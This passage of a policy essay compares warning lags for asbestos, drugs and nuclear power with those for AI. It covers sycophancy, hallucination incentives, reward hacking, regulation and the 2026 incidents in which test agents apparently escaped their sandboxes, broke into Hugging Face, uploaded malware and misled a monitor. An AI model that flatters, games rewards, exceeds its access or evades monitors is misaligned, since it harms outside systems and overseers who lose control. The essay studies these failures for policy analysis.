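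Other numbers would reverse the result, and trial and error works only if errors show up in time to correct them. Thalidomide's effects appeared soon enough, but with asbestos the first results would have taken about 40 years, while builders kept installing it. Wildavsky also judged particular hazards poorly. Hansen and Tickner list seven alleged false alarms from his 1995 book *But Is It True?*, including global warming, and find that five were real risks and none was a false alarm.

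In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks as well as removing them. In his view, the principle seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, such as the dangers of forgoing a replacement for a familiar technology. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His objection is decisive against a rule that ignores the drawbacks of precaution, but it has less force against the original German version, which already required weighing them.

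Supporters and critics of precaution count different risks when they discuss nuclear power. The policy analyst John Graham argued that precaution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped reactor construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. They add that critics leave out radioactive waste, and that the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima showed how much harm an accident can do.

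The dates support their explanation of why orders collapsed, although stricter safety rules later helped make reactors more expensive. But their accounting is narrow too, because it leaves out the smoke from the coal that utilities burned instead. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. The estimate assumes that fossil fuels would have replaced nearly all of the nuclear power, but even a much lower figure would exceed most estimates of deaths from nuclear accidents.

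### Treatments that doctors had to abandon

A slow response to a promising finding can also save lives, because many such findings are wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often preceded sudden death. When researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo. That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

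*A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, looked for similar cases in ten years of articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these, or 40 per cent, the practice proved no better than what it had replaced or than doing less. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the 40 per cent figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. Even so, these reversals may give doctors a better reason than habit to wait for a second trial.

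The same caution is reasonable towards warnings, which can also be wrong. Delay is riskier with a warning, however, if people remain exposed to the possible hazard while researchers check it. People who wait to adopt a new treatment still have the old one.

### What is left of the claim

The strong form is false because some efficiency findings are adopted slowly and some warnings are heeded quickly, and nobody has counted enough of both to test whether the pattern usually holds. The weak form still holds if a further condition is added. It predicts a long delay for thalidomide, because Grünenthal kept the profits and other people bore the harm. But the company stopped selling the drug in eleven days, because anyone could connect the injured babies with it, which made selling it more dangerous to the company than stopping. The delay is long when the harm falls on others and is also slow to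 appear or hard to trace, as with leaded petrol.

Profit alone does not make an efficiency finding spread fast. The people who have to change their work must also gain from it, which the cutters in Sialkot did not, and they must be able to adopt it without scrapping what they have already paid for. Surgeons who took up ether gained from it and had nothing to scrap, but mill owners with a working waterwheel would have had to scrap it.

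## Artificial intelligence companies: which research findings they adopt quickly

Artificial intelligence companies have much less to scrap than mill owners did, because they train new models every few months anyway and can change the method each time. They also keep any savings. Rivals adopted three of the industry's most important efficiency findings within 4 to 19 months, while some published warnings about the same kind of model went unheeded for more than two years.

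### From bigger models to models that reason

A *language model* is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers feed it *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and adjust billions of numbers inside it, called *parameters*, to improve its predictions. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A company with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text.

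*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase model size, data and computing power. It recommended that developers with a fixed amount of computing power train a very large model and stop its training early.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, gave a formula for how language models improve with size, data and computing power. In May, OpenAI, where most of the paper's team worked, announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. AI21 Labs followed with a model of 178 billion in August 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia with one of 530 billion in October, and Google's sister company DeepMind with one of 280 billion in December. GPT-3's abilities probably did more than the formula to persuade these rivals to build large models.

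The earlier advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text turned out to be wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that a company that doubles a model's size should also double its training text. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model and was trained on four times as much text, so it took the same computing power to train. It did better on a wide range of tests.

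*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the 2020 team made the mistake because it relied on the early stages of training, which favoured large models with little training. Companies adopted the finding so quickly that they built several oversized models before anyone corrected it.

The correction spread faster. Meta used it for its LLaMA models in February 2023, eleven months after publication. The DeepMind rule works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Meta used more than 140 for its smallest model. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, the rule minimises the cost of training, while a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

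The third finding was that models can be trained to reason with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A program then checks the answer, for example by running the code the model wrote, and rewards the model if the answer is right.

OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and explained how it was trained. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's first attempt learned from automatic rewards alone and reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this by starting again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

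| Finding | First published or released | Use by a rival | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 19 months |
| Balance of model size and data | March 2022 | Meta, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |

Each of these lags runs until a rival announced a model, but the rival must have started training it earlier. DeepSeek had probably begun its research before o1 came out, so the four-month lag may not measure how long copying takes. All three findings are famous because they worked, and nobody has counted the published improvements that companies ignored.

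### A safety method that made better products

Learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs for goals that are hard to write down, because a program that pursues a slightly wrong goal may do harm. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. One program learned to predict the person's choices, and a second learned to behave in ways the first rated highly. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip.

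The method reached the mass market more than five years later, in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released a chatbot trained with human feedback in March 2023, and Meta released one that July.

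Usefulness explains the rapid spread of training on human preferences better than safety does, but it doesn't fully explain the slow start. Before 2020, language models were so limited that few people would have bought one, however well it followed instructions. Anthropic's researchers had also published work on the method before ChatGPT appeared, partly for safety reasons. By 2025 it was routine. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek gave R1 a final round of this training to make it more helpful and less harmful.

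The method has a flaw that its commercial success made more important. People reward answers they like, and some of those answers are wrong.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic documented it in December 2022. They gave models a short description of a user with particular opinions, then asked a question on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer the user would have chosen, and training on human feedback did not eliminate this tendency. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots, including OpenAI's, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

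On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

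An invented example shows how a small change of this kind can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main reward counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.74. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery.

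OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its written rules for the model discouraged the behaviour and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The update did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

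Once the model's flattery was obvious, OpenAI reacted within days. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch checks and said that behaviour problems could now block a release.

The warning lag was 28 months if counted from Perez's study, but three days if counted from the full release of the update. The lags for thalidomide's effects on nerves and on babies differed in a similar way. Users could recognise extravagant praise in a single conversation and post it online. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice because people rarely have a reason to complain about agreement, and because OpenAI's trial measured whether people were pleased.

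### Guessing

Language models also state false answers confidently when they could admit they don't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained one reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. As a result, developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess.

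Deducting points for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, uses this kind of scoring in a test of factual knowledge. It also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to answer correctly, which it calls the hallucination rate.

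In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, a record, but had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Out of 100 questions, it would get 57 right and about 37 wrong, and would decline or only partly answer the other 6. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones would give it a score of 20. A model with the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 11 per cent would score 52.

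Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, so the spring figures are not directly comparable with those from the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the newest of these models, and the firm had tested the others in late October:

| Model | Company | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
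| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A low rate alone proves little, because a model that declined every question would score 0 per cent. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best combined score when it came out, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Google had evidently found a way to reduce guessing without giving up much knowledge. The high rates of other companies' models, more than a year after Kalai's explanation, therefore seem to be at least partly a matter of priorities.

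Those priorities depend on what buyers compare. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, factual accuracy counts for 10 per cent and avoiding wrong answers for 5 per cent. At those weights, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of wrong answers from 59 to 11 per cent would add 2.4 points to its score. A single point separated the third and fourth models in November, so that gain is worth having. But GPT-6.2 Astra took second place without it, so a company can still rank near the top with a model that guesses.

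### Tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well their models can hack to learn what safeguards to add. They normally run these tests in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

OpenAI had published a warning about such tests in September 2024, in its safety report on o1. In one exercise, the machine that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control program on the computer hosting the test and used it to read the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but also noted that the model had gained more access than intended when its goal proved impossible.

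OpenAI's technical report on the events of 2026 describes the same behaviour on a larger scale. On 8 May an agent, a model that can use software tools, received a task it could not complete without the internet. It tried to break into the service that supplied software to the sandbox. Other agents began leaving one another messages there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed around that time.

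On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents found another way out the next day. They had worked out that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, using exposed passwords and flaws they had discovered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests on 20 July, stopped them and disclosed this publicly the next day.

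In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and began reviewing 141,006 past test runs. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This happened because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told that the machines were offline. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

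OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August it announced stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in training reached the internet through the system that looks up web addresses and put 18 questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

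OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the rules that now apply. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and continually has its strongest models try to escape to find weaknesses. Staff must review the evidence of safety before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the switch fails, every job stops.

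As with asbestos, the length of the delay depends on which warning one counts from:

| Warning | Time until training resumed under the new containment, 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety report on o1, September 2024 | just over 2 years |
| An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet, about 26 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Staff decide not to stop the test, 27 June 2026 | 3 months |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | 10 weeks |
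| An agent reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September 2026 | 11 days |

The first interval is the least fair to OpenAI, because o1 never left the company's own machines and one odd test result is weak grounds for rebuilding a research system. But rivals matched o1's reasoning in four months, while OpenAI was still accidentally giving agents impossible tasks 20 months after its safety report.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models with a "Critical" ability to cause severe harm. But the rule depended on the company recognising that ability in time. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks after other models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most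 of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Once outsiders were involved, both companies moved much faster than the owners of asbestos factories had. The harm was immediate and easy to trace, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Until then, the burden of stopping would have fallen on OpenAI and the risk largely on other companies. The weak form of the claim predicts a slow response under those conditions. The technical report gives a less calculating reason for the decisions in early July, which is that the managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

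### What companies neglected and what nobody could fix

Preventing some of the failures required no new science. Engineers have long known how to disconnect a computer from the internet and check that it is disconnected. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the connections or watching the tests as they ran. OpenAI was already monitoring its riskiest work, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

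When OpenAI replayed the July events through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers knew what to look for by then, so the replay overstates how well the system would have performed at the time, but even an alert a day later would have been early enough. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, and that expense may be one reason the company had not applied it everywhere. A sycophancy test would have cost far less, and Perez's team had already published the questions for one.

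Training a model to stay reliably within its task is a different kind of problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test they were supposed to solve themselves. Developers use the term *reward hacking* when a model earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, and all leading models still do it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September the agent got around its internet restrictions even though its training already penalised this.

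Anthropic's investigation produced similar evidence. In July the company described its incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the record and added clues that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

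In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but it could not find a single cause of the original behaviour, and its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. One of its new monitors also missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Isolation cannot fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

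Companies could not have adopted a cure for reward hacking, because nobody had one. But a company that cannot fix a model's behaviour can still delay training or testing it, as OpenAI did for 11 days. A longer delay would hurt the company's business more, particularly if rivals did not delay too.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed that companies shorten the warning lag by adopting rough safety rules early and revising them repeatedly, as they do with products. He expected that waiting for a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. OpenAI's rules of August, September and November 2026 developed through roughly this kind of revision, with each change following a failure or further testing. The approach depends on companies noticing their failures quickly. OpenAI noticed the September escape in 15 minutes, but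 Anthropic found its January break-in only because another company's accident had prompted it to check.

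## Governments and warnings about artificial intelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their own rules within weeks of the break-ins of July 2026. But a company can loosen its own rules, and its rivals can ignore them. A government can set limits that bind them all. The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models took effect in August 2025. That was 65 years after a leading scientist warned that people might lose control of learning machines, but little more than two years after the heads of the main AI companies warned of human extinction.

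### Warnings before there was anything to limit

In May 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published an article on automation in the journal *Science*. He argued that a learning machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied in September that a machine has no will and does only what people have instructed it to do.

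Neither man could point to a machine that had caused this kind of harm, and no company was selling one. So measuring the delay from 1960 is even less fair than measuring the delay before Britain's asbestos ban from 1898, when workers were already breathing the dust. In 2016 an Obama administration report on AI considered long-term worries about superintelligent machines and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

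In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No leading company paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

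Researchers had also been warning about more ordinary harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. The two kinds of warning are best treated separately, each with its own lag, as with asbestosis and asbestos cancer. European officials began with the ordinary harms.

### Europe's law and California's two bills

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The draft came out 19 months before ChatGPT and contained almost nothing about *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Negotiators added rules for these models before the European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce the risk of severe harm and report serious incidents.

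The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.5 billion euros.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models assess the risk of catastrophe and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked three experts to advise him on better rules. Their working group published its advice in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

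| Warning | EU duties begin, August 2025 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | EU enforcement begins, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's article, May 1960 | 65 years | 65 years | 66 years |
| Call for a pause, March 2023 | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | 2 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 2 months |

Counted from 2023, these lags are short compared with the 53 years for leaded petrol. They may not be over, however, because nobody has shown that either law reduces the danger. Three years is also a long time in the AI industry. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei points out that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in describing progress as fast,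 but the pace is not in serious dispute.

Rapid progress can also make a law out of date before it has much effect. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student article in the *Washington University Law Review*, examines the thresholds in SB 1047. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts had estimated that this much computing would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, a developer could use more than three times as many operations for $100 million without coming under the law. The state could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold.

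A threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper, as the bill's did, is about right if only the newest models pose a serious risk. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous as it becomes cheaper to train, and more people can then afford to train one. Training the Chinese model R1 took about 3 per cent of the operations specified in the bill's threshold, yet R1 beat leading models from only a few months earlier on one test of general ability. An early draft of the bill had covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from industry.

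### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued in a letter that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues compare such demands with the arguments that delayed limits on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print a passage from the letter beside a 1965 passage about tobacco and a 1990 passage about the climate, and ask readers to guess which is which.

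The passages are hard to tell apart, which shows that people who want delay ask for more evidence. But a request for more evidence isn't always an attempt to delay. More evidence would have helped the American officials who rushed to vaccinate the country against swine flu in 1976.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that companies hold the evidence governments need. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published an account of its cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down possible dangers, because a jury may later read the documents. If a government waits for evidence but does not require anyone to record it, the evidence may take a long time to appear.

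The working group that advised Newsom came to a similar view. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 31 per cent for measures to reduce risks and 15 per cent for the effects of models after release. The report recommends public disclosure, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

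They also argue that evidence includes sound predictions as well as observed damage, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Their example of waiting too long is the internet, which was designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and disabled or slowed 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. By then the insecure design was becoming too widespread to replace. This kind of lock-in is weaker for AI models because companies replace them every few months, but it could still develop in the businesses and public services that come to depend on the models.

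The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with failures. They would rather strengthen defences that work against many kinds of misuse, such as computer security.

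In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a related position, arguing for a high standard of evidence for policies that would commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties do not refute the article's argument, just as Ronald Fisher's fees from tobacco manufacturers did not refute his.

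Much of the dispute is about how burdensome a rule would be. Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which are much less burdensome and produce evidence.

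An invented example shows how the cost of a rule affects the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent one such accident in a hundred, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of an accident is above 1 per cent. A rule that delays every new model costs $20 billion a year and would prevent half of the accidents, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 40 per cent. An official who can say only that the chance is between 2 and 30 per cent has enough evidence to justify the first rule but not the second.

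Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody can defend even that wide range. The calculation is also unreliable for the largest harms. If the accident is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any rule, so the answer depends entirely on a probability estimate that nobody can check.

The two sides agree on more than their arguments suggest. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California advice, which favours many of the same process rules as Casper and colleagues, and Narayanan reviewed its draft. Casper and colleagues report that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 process rules they recommend, and the United States only one. The harder disagreement is over burdensome measures such as licences and pauses. Reporting rules also don't guarantee that anyone will act on the reports. The FDA spent decades collecting evidence on antibiotics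 in animal feed before farmers had to stop using them to promote growth.

### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 the American government imposed a costly limit and published almost no evidence for it. President Donald Trump had just signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

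On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

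The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found with other public models. The company warned that the same standard would block nearly all new models from leading companies.

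The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

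Officials can evidently act quickly when they already have the legal power, which the Surgeon General lacked in 1925. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the danger was real. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaws minor, and the government has not published evidence that they were serious.

Critics with very different politics objected to how the government had acted. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, called the new arrangements "a licensing system in disguise". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the government's framework for reviewing models as voluntary in name only. The White House finished that framework in August but kept it secret.

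In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She compares these models with encryption software. The government kept its methods of assessing that software classified but published the key lengths that brought a product under export controls. Companies could therefore work out their obligations in advance, which AI developers cannot do if the threshold is secret.

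The break-ins that began less than two weeks after the controls ended happened during companies' own tests, so reviewing models shortly before release would probably not have prevented them. Europe's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers may dispute whether it covers the break-ins. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a year earlier that oversight include internal testing, as it does for research on dangerous microbes.

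### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-ins, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to stop them from entering other computer systems in unintended ways. Each company would also have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor test them and an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

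The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

The government has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should have its internal team and auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its controls, and a board committee should have met to review whether the company is complying. These dates make the promise easier to check than Robert Kehoe's offer to withdraw leaded petrol if anyone proved it harmful. But Business Standard's *US AI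 accord* notes that the accord does not provide a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass while meeting very different standards.

Lindsey's history of steamboats shows that a government can act quickly but leave safety standards undefined. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law 73 days later. The law required inspections and "suitable" lifeboats but did not define what was safe or suitable, and local judges chose the inspectors.

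In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a stricter law only 33 days later, requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly patched boiler, exploded, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

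The warning lag after the *Moselle* explosion was ten weeks if measured to the first law, and 33 years if measured to a system with consistent enforcement. The accord is weaker than the law of 1838 in one respect, because it is voluntary and the law was compulsory. But AI companies understand their technology much better than a district judge understood boilers, and they could write good standards if they chose to.

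### Executives who publicise the danger

Unlike tobacco companies, which told smokers that cigarettes were safe, several leaders of AI companies say in public that their products could be catastrophic, and some ask for limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In November he proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

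In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings of existential risk also serve AI companies. In his view, talk of future catastrophe makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He points out that executives who signed the March 2023 call for a pause did not pause their own work. Musk, for example, was setting up a new AI company at the time.

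This shows that giving a public warning requires little sacrifice, but not that the people who give it are insincere. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals whatever its leaders believed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. The warnings also did not prevent Europe from regulating present harms, since the AI Act covers discrimination as well as catastrophe.

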